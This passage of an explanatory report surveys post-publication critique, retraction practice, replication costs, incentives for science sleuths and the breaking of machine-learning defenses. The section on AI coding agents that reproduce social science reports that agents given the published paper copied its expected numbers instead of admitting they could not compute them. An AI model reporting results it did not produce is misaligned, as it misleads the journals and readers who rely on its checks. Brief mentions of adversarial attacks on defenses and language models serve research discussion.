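Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, read the policies of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines. They found that 123 of the journals had no way to submit a critique, and the other 207 often set limits. Where a policy gave a maximum length, the median was 1,000 words. Where it gave a deadline, the median was 12 weeks after publication, so a critique submitted several months after a paper appears may be too late.

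Medical journals were the most open to critiques but also set the strictest limits, with a median maximum length of 400 words and a median deadline of four weeks after publication. *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two weeks, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed 175 words within three. A letter that short has room to report that 20 patients' records were copied, but not to show a reanalysis.

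Few critiques appear even in journals that accept them. Hardwicke and colleagues randomly sampled 2,066 articles from 2018 and found that 39 of them, or 1.9%, had a link to a critique. In 15 of the 22 disciplines, no sampled article had one. The 39 articles had 58 critiques in total, and only seven of those included a new analysis or new data. Authors replied to 44 critiques and maintained in 41 replies that their conclusions were unchanged. Journals issued two corrections. Half of the critiques were behind a paywall, including seven about articles that were free to read.

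The 1.9% is probably too low, because it misses critiques that a journal printed but did not link to the original. The survey also couldn't count letters that editors rejected, such as those Baggerly and Coombes wrote about the Duke signatures. Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge whether the criticized authors were right to stand by their conclusions.

Accepted comments can take a long time to appear. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) found that the average gap between an article and a published comment ranged from about 5 to 22 months, depending on the set of papers.

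### PubPeer and blogs

The statistician could post the finding on PubPeer the same afternoon. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) followed 14,290 papers that PubPeer users had reported for errors or misconduct. Journals had issued a correction, expression of concern or retraction for 21.5% of them. Because notices are slow to arrive, the paper estimated that the figure for articles from 2019 would eventually reach 34%. Corrections typically came 296 days after the comment, and retractions 541 days after. For the breathing trial, that would mean a correction the following April or a retraction the December after that.

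These figures don't show how often PubPeer causes a correction, since journals might have acted on some of the papers anyway. PubPeer also doesn't check whether comments are true, so some of the papers may not have needed a notice. The response depended heavily on the journal. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had acted on 38% of its reported papers and *Oncotarget* on 13%. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) found that, in this one area of genetics, critics had commented on 353 *Oncotarget* papers and the journal had retracted 16.

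A blog gives the critic more room for charts and data files, and it seems to work about as well. Journals later corrected or retracted 23% of the papers reported on Brookes's blog, according to Ortega and Delgado-Quirós.

A post can also lead to a formal investigation by the journal. Most large publishers follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body. COPE's *Dealing with concerns about the integrity of published research* (2023) advises journals to investigate concerns however they arrive and to set a timeline for responding.

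### Expressions of concern and retractions

The statistician could write to the journal instead. COPE revised its advice to editors in August 2025. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a correction is for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions, and a retraction needs clear evidence of unreliable findings or misconduct. An expression of concern covers cases in between, such as when authors can't immediately supply information the editors have requested.

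If the researchers produce the trial's original records and these show that someone pasted 20 rows by mistake, the journal could still retract the paper because its finding no longer holds. If they reply that the records are lost, an expression of concern is more likely. If they don't reply, the journal should not delay a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE also advises warning readers early when a credible case will take several months. It sets no deadline for the final decision because cases vary too much, its chair said. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, called this too vague.

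Editors often take years to decide what to do about a reported paper. From 2017 onward, Shivantha, Au and colleagues reported 891 suspicious papers to the journals that had published them. Their *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) found that 263 had an outcome by April 2024: 152 retractions, 75 expressions of concern, six corrections and 30 decisions that no action was needed. Allowing for the unresolved cases, it estimated that only 13% were decided within a year and that the median wait was 38 months, compared with the two months a British parliamentary committee had recommended.

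The critics ran this study themselves, but 86% of the decisions were retractions or expressions of concern, so most of the complaints that led to a decision seem to have been justified. Editors may have decided the clearest cases first, in which case a smaller share of the complaints about the other 628 papers would be justified.

Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions at ten major publishers from 1997 to early 2026. The median time from publication to retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 4.3 years at PLoS, an open-access publisher. These times include the period before anyone complained, and mass retractions heavily affect the medians. Sage retracted nearly 700 articles from one journal in April 2025, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*.

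Journals seldom warn readers before retracting a paper. The same ten publishers had issued only 2,293 expressions of concern, a fifth of them at Sage. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that only 40 of 887 retracted papers had previously received a correction or expression of concern. Retraction notices may also give little explanation. Oppenlaender counted more than 9,500 IEEE retractions that came with limited information or none. Journals sometimes change a paper without any notice. Aquarius and colleagues found that one journal had replaced a faulty image this way, and it added a correction notice only after they complained.

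### Rebuttals on arXiv

The statistician could also write a full paper and upload it to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Moderators check that a submission is suitable but don't send it to reviewers, so a rebuttal can appear within days and at any length. It stays online permanently and other researchers can cite it, though the journal's page doesn't link to it.

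Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who use AI. The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the total two years earlier. Rejected submissions count toward the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns.

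The limit applies in every subject, so it presumably covers rebuttals too. It should rarely delay people who break defenses, since they can report many breaks in one paper, as Tramèr and colleagues did with thirteen. But it could slow a critic who wanted to post separate short rebuttals to many papers.

The Decoder reports that arXiv now requires outside peer review before it accepts review articles and position papers in computer science, but not ordinary research papers. A paper that reports the results of an attack on a defense is ordinary research, but a critic who only argues that a field's evidence is weak might first have to get the paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue.

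### Broken but unmarked

People who break machine learning defenses can publish their critiques more easily than the statistician, because conferences accept attacks as new papers. But the paper that proposed the defense usually stays unchanged.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the big conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after accepting it, and no procedure for attaching a correction. They can't make authors withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. ICLR lets anyone comment publicly on its review website, but few people see the comments and they carry little weight.

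So critics publish most freely in robustness research, but the field does little to mark the papers they refute. The deadline study now carries a retraction notice. A student who finds a broken defense through a search engine may see only the accuracy its designers reported, and has to look through later papers that cite it to learn that it failed. Such citations may be a weak way to correct the record. *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science* (2023) mentions research that found PubPeer comments contributed more to correction than negative citations did.

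By COPE's standard, a successful attack on a defense could justify retracting the defense paper, because it is clear evidence that a finding is unreliable. Retracting every paper whose defense is broken would be excessive, though, because a retraction suggests misconduct. A link from the defense paper to the attack would be enough to inform readers.

Conferences can correct their records if someone has the authority to do it. More than 98% of the 10,094 IEEE retractions that Oppenlaender counted were conference papers. ACM, a computing society that also publishes many conference papers, had only 354 retractions, and 348 of them involved compromised peer review, almost all from one incident. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". The ACM count seems incomplete, because only six of the retractions had other causes, yet ACM retracted 38 papers over the citation manipulation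 that Pirelli had written about.

### The proposed refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for papers that refute or criticize earlier ones. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something important. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

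Most of their examples come from outside robustness research:

- A paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 claimed that replacing a model's training data with a small synthetic set protected people's privacy. Carlini and two colleagues replied in a preprint that the method was no more private than a naive alternative.
- An influential OpenAI paper from 2020 gave a formula for how far a way of selecting a model's best answers shifts its output. Later studies relied on the formula, which turned out to give only an upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had rechecked those studies.
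- A researcher found that a new training method had looked good partly because its designers had tuned the standard method badly. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this, and reported it only on Twitter.
- Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, comes from a paper with two authors and nearly 14,000 citations. One of the two has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

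Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely on anecdotes and that there are probably two sides to each. They are also not neutral, because in three of the five disputes they discuss at greatest length, the critics included people who co-wrote the proposal. Their examples show that corrections can get lost but don't establish how often this happens.

One objection to a separate track for critiques is that conferences already publish important ones in the main program. Proponents answer that reviewers are often indifferent to such papers or have ties to the work being criticized. One critic submitted a paper to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to argue hard to get it accepted. The objection is fairly strong for robustness research, where the paper attacking the ICLR defenses won a best paper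 award. A separate track would help critics in this field more by linking their work to the papers whose defenses they broke than by publishing it.

Opponents might also fear petty or hostile submissions, which Schaeffer and colleagues hope to prevent through the review criteria and a right of reply. Refutations can also be wrong, which is a harder problem. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the case of a defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". Its attackers first concluded that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Involving a defense's designers in the review might catch some of these mistakes, but probably not all.

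### What NeurIPS adopted

NeurIPS, one of the conferences the proposal was aimed at, made reproducibility papers an official track for its December 2026 meeting in Sydney. The track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes the track as the challenge's first dedicated venue within a major machine learning conference. The organizers wanted to reward work that the field tends to overlook because it emphasizes novelty, and they value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

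The rules in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* differ from the proposal in several ways.

| | Proposed refutations track | NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To correct wrong or misleading claims | To test whether published claims reproduce and generalize |
| Papers it covers | Influential machine learning papers | Papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025 |
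| Who reviews | The conference, with the criticized authors involved | TMLR, followed by a light check that the paper suits the track |
| Where accepted papers appear | In the conference's own program and record | At the conference, but in TMLR's proceedings |
| Link from the original paper | Yes | No provision for one |

The difference in purpose matters because anyone who reran a weak attack on a broken defense would reproduce the designers' accuracy figure. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the word "refutations" partly for this reason. They also point out that some claims are too vague to refute. Carlini complained that the designers of InstaHide, a method for hiding private training images, called it private without defining what that meant, so nobody could write a paper claiming to break it.

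A paper attacking a defense published in 2025 could probably qualify for the NeurIPS track if it were presented as a test of a published claim and TMLR certified it as a reproducibility study. A paper attacking one of the 2018 defenses would be too late to qualify. In both cases, the original defense paper would remain unmarked under the track's rules.

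## What a check costs and who has access

Checking a published result can take anything from a minute to several years. Laboratory replications are among the slowest checks because the critic has to recreate the cells, animals and procedures behind the result.

### The cancer biology project

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat important experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. The Center for Open Science ran it with Science Exchange, an online marketplace for laboratory services. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report that they finished few of the planned experiments.

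| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | 53 |
| Plan submitted for peer review | 97 | 32 |
| Plan accepted | 87 | 29 |
| Started | 76 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

Most of the experiments that were dropped were dropped before lab work began. No paper described its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without asking questions. Some left out how many cells to inject into each mouse, or on which days to measure the result. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never answered. Some questioned the value of replications and declined to assist. Authors who faced more questions were only slightly less helpful, so workload explains little of the difference. The data were public for just four experiments, and for 68% the team got no data even after asking.

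Authors who were willing to share materials couldn't always do so. One group agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the institutions still hadn't finalized the paperwork after more than a year, so the replication team made its own.

Two-thirds of the experiments that started needed changes to the agreed plan, and the team could make all the changes in only 41% of those. In one case, at least 80% of a batch of cancer cells had to carry a particular gene before the cells could go into mice. The team tried new cells and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80% and gave up, so the original claim that killing certain cells shrinks tumors remained untested.

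The team budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent an average of $52,574 on each of the 29 that reached the laboratory. The total was $1,524,640, or about $30,500 per completed experiment. (The article's discussion gives about $53,000 per experiment, but this seems to be the cost per paper.) These sums exclude project staff, donated materials and discounts. A replication took 197 weeks on average, including 90 weeks of experiments.

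For that price, the team got evidence that no reanalysis could have provided. Where the original papers reported a positive effect, the effect in the replications was 85% smaller on average, according to eLife's *Effort to repeat key cancer biology experiments reveals challenges and opportunities*.

### What each kind of check needs

Baggerly and Coombes spent about 1,500 hours checking the Duke signatures, though they needed no laboratory. When authors have posted usable data and code, a day may be enough. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes events in 2024 where teams of three had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and try up to two robustness checks. Teams working without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time. A full report from a replication game takes longer. *PaperRepro*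 (2026), which proposes a way to automate such work, reports that the Institute for Replication's study of 110 papers involved 347 researchers.

Screening a posted spreadsheet for copied rows takes even less work. A sleuth who posts on PubPeer as Campanula hypopolia has written a program for this, and estimates that a person needs about three hours to analyze and report each suspicious file.

| Check | Materials and data | Code | Skill | Permission or help | Documented time or cost |
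|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicated images | The published article | None | A trained eye | None | About a minute per paper in the 2016 survey |
| Search for copied data | A posted data file | A screening program | Some statistics | None if the file is public | About 3 hours per suspicious file |
| Break of an image defense | The released model | The defense's code, or a rebuilt version | Machine learning | None | Attackers rarely report hours |
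| Reproduction | The authors' data | The authors' code | The right software | The authors', if they haven't posted the files | A team of three for up to 7 hours |
| Robustness check | The authors' data | Usually the authors' code | Knowledge of the subfield | As above | 13 days per team at the replication games |
| Reconstruction of an unclear analysis | Whatever data are available | Written from scratch | Expert statistics | The authors' answers | About 1,500 hours for the Duke signatures |
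| Laboratory replication | Cells, animals, chemicals and a full protocol | Sometimes | A specialist laboratory | The authors' and often their institution's | 197 weeks and $52,574 per paper |

In the 2018 study of image defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. Released code could have saved most of that work. Some defenses take very little effort to break once the attacker has the code, such as the 2024 defense that was broken with a one-line change.

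Language models can take more computation to attack. Nasr and colleagues report that one widely used automated attack queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to improve one short string of text. They describe existing automated attacks as slow and expensive.

### Testing the original and testing a copy

When the model that a defense paper makes a claim about is released, an attacker can test the claim on that model. The designers then can't object that the attacker's version was trained under different conditions.

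A laboratory critic has to run a second version of the experiment, so a different result may mean that either the original or the copy was wrong. Errington and colleagues had this problem with an experiment on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. They could not get all of the original cell lines, and the reviewers who approved their plan did not object to substitutes. When the results failed to match the original, reviewers suggested that the different cells might be the reason and wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive", but the team refused. The reviewers could have been right, but finding out would have taken another experiment.

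Most social science falls in between. A critic with the original dataset can check the published numbers directly, but the paper's claim is usually about people in general, and testing that takes new participants. The authors may also not share the data, and SCORE's researchers could not get data for most of the papers they sampled.

### Missing code and closed models

Attackers lose much of their advantage when designers don't release their code. Attackers who have to rebuild the defense, as Carlini and Wagner often did in 2017, may be testing a faulty copy, just as critics who repeat a laboratory experiment may not reproduce it correctly.

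Access to the model matters too. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- The attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients.
- The attacker can only send inputs, but sees the score the model gives to each possible output.
- The attacker can only send inputs and read the final answers.

Customers of a commercial model can often only query it. They can't compute a gradient directly, and each query may cost money. The company's terms may also forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, so an outsider may need permission to run the test. If the company later changes or withdraws the model, readers can't repeat the attack on the version the critic tested. Outside checks of these models depend on the company's consent, just as psychologists who need a colleague's unpublished data depend on the colleague's consent.

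### AI agents that rerun social science

Much of the work of reproducing a paper is dealing with missing software packages, file paths that exist only on the author's computer, and programs that no longer run. AI agents, which use a language model to write and run code on their own, have become good at fixing such problems. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can get a paper's code running and report its results. When it came out in 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that one agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others solved 97%. Carlini had built one of the agents that came close to a perfect score on the earlier version.

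Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much time an agent saves. Five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the saving, because 5 of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit, and none of the 25 with an agent did. The agent needed no help after setup in 19 of its 25 sessions. But the researchers had no verified answers to check their results against, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.

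Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and checked their answers. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and both agents identified all ten. When they could read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper when they should have reported that they couldn't calculate it. A journal that relied on such an agent could certify results that nobody had reproduced. Withholding the paper helps prevent this but slightly lowers accuracy on the other tasks.

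False alarms are more likely when an agent has to write the analysis itself. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and methods descriptions from 48 papers, but not the code or the results. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right more than 85% of the time, and more than 70% of their estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval. People had already reproduced the results of all 48 papers with the original code, so a mismatch usually didn't mean the published number was wrong. Most mismatches arose because the papers described their methods incompletely.

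The agents' confidence scores don't help a person choose which results to recheck. In repeated runs on CORE-Bench, agents were right 93% of the time but gave their answers an average confidence of 32%, and that confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Finding mistakes in code is a different skill from running it. In the 2024 events, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91% of results, about the same as teams without it, but they found fewer major coding errors. Teams that let ChatGPT lead reproduced only 37%. The models they used are now badly out of date, so the 37% is weak evidence about current agents. But the newer success rates don't show that agents have become good at finding errors, because Alizadeh and colleagues chose results already known to reproduce, apart from the ten impossible tasks.

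### Hugging Face's 19-day challenge

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets, invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge assessed their records of the work.

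| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Different teams reached conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

These groups overlap. The 23% includes disputed claims, and reviewers later found that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, so the figure is not an error rate for ICML papers. The published summary doesn't give the number of wrong falsifications, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it. Many other claims remained undecided because the original materials were missing or the participant had run only a small version of the experiment. Still, several problems held up, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the formula in a paper and the one in its code. Authors have confirmed some of the findings and started making corrections.

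Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) awarded two points for either a full reproduction or a full falsification, so the scoring gave participants no reason to prefer one result over the other. A small-scale reproduction earned one point. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. The credit and $4,000 in prizes come to about $8.50 per paper. The real cost was higher, because participants worked for free and many probably paid for their own agents. It was still far below the $52,574 for a cancer paper.

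### Automated searches for copied data

Programs can also look for signs of fabrication. By October 2025, Campanula hypopolia had run the copying detector on about 180 recent spreadsheets from Dryad, a public archive of research data, and counted ten cases of likely fabrication, or roughly 5%. Of the first three cases, one had led to a correction and another to an erratum, and the sleuth expected the journal to retract the third paper. The senior author of the paper with the erratum denied fabricating anything.

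These figures come from a grant application and don't include the number of innocent files the program flagged. If 5% holds across the 20,000 suitable articles on Dryad, there would be 1,000 cases, which the sleuth estimated would take 3,000 hours of human work. If the program also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 19,000 articles, clearing those 190 teams would take another 380 hours at two hours each. Searching with the program takes almost no effort, but a person still has to decide what each match means and then persuade a journal to act.

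### Is cheap checking enough?

Economics offers a partial test of whether access to data and code leads researchers to publish checks, because many of its leading journals required authors to post both long before agents could run them. Replication packages became common in those journals before the first replication game, yet economists published very few replications. The turnout for that game suggests that many economists were willing to check a paper once someone organized the work.

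This test has weaknesses. Nobody seems to have measured how often economists checked papers before and after the journals' rules, so checking may have increased from an even lower level. Counts of published replications also miss private checks, including course assignments that, unlike Herndon's, were never published. And only some checks were easy, since many packages lacked the raw data or the code for cleaning them.

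A second comparison is with the rest of machine learning, where researchers also release models and code. In the Hugging Face challenge, volunteers with agents examined papers from these areas quickly. But critics in these areas have no routine like the one in robustness research, and their corrections can get lost, as Schaeffer and colleagues' examples show. The effort of checking may still explain part of the difference, since many AI papers come without code, as Hugging Face told the agents in its challenge. But it probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because attackers were already breaking defenses in 2017, when they had to rebuild most of them from scratch.

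## What critics gain and lose

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild most of the detectors they attacked in 2017, but they published the work as a research paper, which counted toward their careers like any other. Data sleuths rarely get that kind of credit, and some have had to hire lawyers.

### Awards for breaking defenses

The 2018 paper that broke seven defenses won one of two best paper awards at its conference (ICML, 2018). Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2018 Paper* (2026) ranks it third among that year's papers. The ranking doesn't compare the paper with the defenses it attacked, so it can't show that attackers are cited more than designers. But attackers do have an advantage in citations, because anyone who proposes a new defense has to explain why it won't fail in the same way and will probably cite the paper that described the failure.

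Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after a PhD. Carlini's homepage lists six best paper awards for attack work. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes choosing between a job at Anthropic, a new security nonprofit with several potential funders, and a university post. Tramèr, who led the 2020 study, is now an assistant professor at ETH Zürich and has won best paper awards and several grants, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr*.

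These are two of the field's most successful people, so their careers don't show what an ordinary attacker can expect. In *Why I attack*, Carlini says he has co-written more attacks on defenses against adversarial examples than everyone else combined, and that few other people seem to want to do this work. If breaking defenses reliably led to a good job, more people would presumably do it.

### What a replication earns in economics

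Economists have had less to gain from checking each other's work. *Replication studies in economics* (Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues, 2019) found that replications made up 0.1% of publications in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014.

Galiani, Gertler and Romero partly blame what they call overturn bias in *Incentives for Replication in Economics* (2017), an early version of their 2018 comment in *Nature*. Of the 204 editors they surveyed at 11 leading journals, 43% answered. Almost all the respondents said they would in principle publish a replication that overturned the original result, but only 29% would consider one that confirmed it.

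If journals preferred failed replications to confirmations, they would mislead readers about how often papers replicate. Suppose economists try to replicate 100 papers and 35 fail, and journals publish every failure but only 29% of the confirmations.

| Result of the replication | Completed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Overturns the original | 35 | 35 |
| Confirms the original | 65 | 19 |

About 65% of the published replications would report a failure, although only 35% of the papers failed. A replicator who knew this would also have a reason to keep trying new analyses until one failed.

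The evidence that journals behave this way is weaker. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds research on development programs, commissioned 27 replications at about $25,000 each. Researchers completed 20, and seven of those overturned some of the original results. Only one of the 20 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal by 2017, and it was one of the seven. A random pick from the 20 would have been one of the seven 35% of the time, so this is little evidence of what editors prefer. It does show that replicators had little chance of publishing, whether or not they overturned the original results.

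One complaint the paper quotes, about a replication report's "unnecessarily aggressive tone", comes from a reply Galiani co-wrote to people who had checked his work. He and his co-authors on the paper want journals to check code themselves after accepting an article but before publishing it, so that nobody's career depends on finding a mistake. Many leading economics journals now run authors' code, but few look for errors in it.

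Replicators who do get published may not get much attention. In *Is economics self-correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) studied replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found substantive problems. The study won its journal's best article award, according to WEAI's *2025 Best EI Article Award Announced*, so economists can win recognition for studying replications even if replicators get little.

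A replication can be a good use of time even if it gets few citations. *Do Replications Really Receive Fewer Citations?*, by Coupé, Logchies and Reed, argues that a replication should be compared with the paper the replicator would otherwise have written. People usually compare it with the famous original, which the replicator could not have written. If the alternative paper would have had 15 citations, a replication with 20 was the better choice, even if the original has 400. Coupé and colleagues therefore compare 428 replications with, among other things, the same authors' other work and other articles in the same journal issue.

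Editors have little to gain either. Klemin reports that the Institute for Replication checked 17 papers from two issues of the *American Economic Review* and found that many of the results were not robust. A journal that cooperates with such a project takes on extra work and may discredit papers it chose to publish.

### Prizes and paid work for sleuths

A few sleuths have gained jobs, recognition or money through the work. Nick Wise, whose work led to more than 850 retractions, now works for the publisher Taylor & Francis, according to Retraction Watch. In 2021, Bik won the John Maddox Prize, which honors people who stand up for sound science despite hostility. *The Rise of the Science Sleuths* (Wapner, 2024) reports that a lawyer paid Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, $18,000 to examine studies behind an experimental Alzheimer's drug. David's share of the Dana-Farber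 settlement was far larger, but hardly any sleuth can expect such a payment.

Funding for studying and organizing scrutiny has also grown. The European Research Council is spending €8 million over six years on a project about how and why science fails to correct itself, according to Grove. Coefficient Giving, which supports the Institute for Replication, now has a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress, though research on how science works is only one part of it.

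Sleuths disagree about whether they should be paid. Sanders, the Purdue biologist whom Croce sued, is among those who want sleuths to get more gratitude and professional reward. David worries that paying them would bring academia's failed structures to sleuthing, and points out that they have achieved a lot without pay.

### "Research parasites" and "methodological terrorism"

In January 2016 Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote an editorial about sharing data from medical trials. They reported that some researchers feared "research parasites", people who would use data others had collected, perhaps even to try to disprove the original conclusions. Many scientists were outraged, since trying to disprove conclusions is a normal part of science. Drazen wrote a few days later that the journal supported data sharing. Other scientists founded the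 Research Parasite Awards, which recognize good work with other people's data.

The editorial also raised a fairer concern, that someone who spends years recruiting patients may get little credit if a stranger publishes the best findings from the data first. But that is an argument for giving data collectors more credit or a head start, not for keeping data from critics.

That September, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a Princeton psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, spread online. Fiske accused some critics of "methodological terrorism", meaning attacks on researchers' reputations and careers on social media, where no editor or reviewer could restrain them. The published version omitted the phrase. Fiske deliberately named nobody, which spared the critics public shaming but left readers unable to tell whether she was describing bullying or ordinary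 criticism. Bloggers could also reply that they had little choice, since many journals refuse critiques or allow only a few weeks to submit one.

### Complaints, subpoenas and pseudonyms

Some sleuths have faced legal complaints and risks to their safety. Bik questioned many papers by Didier Raoult, a French microbiologist who had promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. Raoult's lawyer accused her of harassment and blackmail, and she and Boris Barbour, an organizer of PubPeer, became the subjects of a legal complaint. In April 2021 one of Raoult's colleagues posted a screenshot that revealed Bik's home address.

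When investors sued Cassava Sciences, the company developing the Alzheimer's drug, Schrag had to hand over documents even though he was not a party to the lawsuit. He told Wapner that this cost him tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. When Cassava demanded documents too, a foundation, the Scientific Integrity Fund, helped him pay. Schrag also learned that an early mentor had allegedly manipulated images in papers they had written together, and he asked the journals to retract them.

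Suing a critic can also be expensive. After Croce lost his cases against Sanders and *The New York Times*, a court ordered a sheriff to seize and sell his property to pay more than $1 million in legal fees.

Many sleuths use pseudonyms to protect themselves. Kevin Patrick, a financial adviser near Seattle, first posted on PubPeer under a pseudonym, partly to protect his business and partly because he thought authors would ignore someone who wasn't a scientist. Pseudonyms are less useful to people inside a laboratory, because the boss can often guess who had access to the data. Barbour said young scientists risk ending their careers if they call out their boss.

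Critics' relationship with the people they criticize may matter as much as the field. Athalye was a first-year graduate student when he attacked the work of researchers at other institutions, and Herndon was a doctoral student when he corrected two famous economists. Both became well known for it. Perez, the medical student at Duke, criticized the laboratory he worked in, without success.

These are individual cases, so they don't show how often sleuths suffer for their criticism. They also leave out anyone who noticed a problem and was too afraid to mention it.

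### The complaints about sleuths

Kate Gallin Heffernan, a lawyer who advises institutions on misconduct investigations, says that allegations can end a career even if nobody substantiates them. A PubPeer comment can damage a researcher's reputation even when the researcher answers it satisfactorily. Marc Tessier-Lavigne stepped down as president of Stanford University after PubPeer users questioned images in papers he had co-written, although an investigation for the university's trustees cleared him of research misconduct. Clearing him did not establish that the images were sound, but people who remember only the headlines may miss the distinction.

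Skilled sleuths don't seem to raise many false alarms. Of the 782 papers with duplications in Bik's 2016 survey, authors had disproved her concerns in at most 10 (just over 1%), according to a *New Yorker* profile that Wapner cites. She could have made more mistakes than that, because authors whose journals never contacted them had little reason to prove her wrong. Less careful sleuths presumably make more mistakes.

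Public criticism can also be hardest on junior researchers, who often make the figures but have no tenure or reputation to protect them. Bik tries to limit the damage by tagging authors on social media only when they are eminent in their fields. Carlini used a similar rule when criticizing a computer scientist by name, explaining that the man was a tenured full professor. Neither rule fully protects junior authors, because anyone can look up who else wrote the paper.

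Sarah Jackson, executive editor of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, said some sleuths are "on a crusade" and don't respect the process journals have to follow. One sleuth, who uses the name Claire Francis, told a journal employee, "You are complicit in fraud." That accusation is unfair to an editor who is waiting for an author's original files. But sleuths' impatience is understandable when *Nature* took about two and a half years after the first PubPeer comments to retract a famous 2006 Alzheimer's paper with manipulated images.

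Critics of sleuthing also say it rewards people for finding fault. Schrag's fee came from a lawyer whose clients already suspected misconduct, and David could collect money only if the government did. Readers should know about such payments, but they can still check the images themselves. David's payment came after years of unpaid work.

Sleuths often hear that they exaggerate trivial errors or are jealous of more successful scientists. David admits that it may irritate him to see people who have published manipulated images hold senior research jobs, but says his motives don't matter if he is right. Sanders asks how the sleuths' critics would keep the literature accurate instead. He also suspects that the loudest complaints come from people who have broken the rules themselves, which may sometimes be true but doesn't address the complaints of people who have been wrongly accused.

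### What attackers have to lose

Carlini has faced personal hostility too. He had broken several defenses from the group that developed Glaze, led by University of Chicago professor Ben Zhao. By Carlini's account, Zhao attacked his motives on a chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini replied that he had sent the group a draft to check for errors, and that delay would have hurt artists, who can't take back images they have already posted.

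Employers can also hinder attackers. Carlini left Google DeepMind after seven years because getting security and privacy papers approved for publication had become much harder. He had several other options, which a less famous researcher might not have had. None of this is as serious as a subpoena or a published home address, though attackers who gave up after a bad experience may not have written about it.

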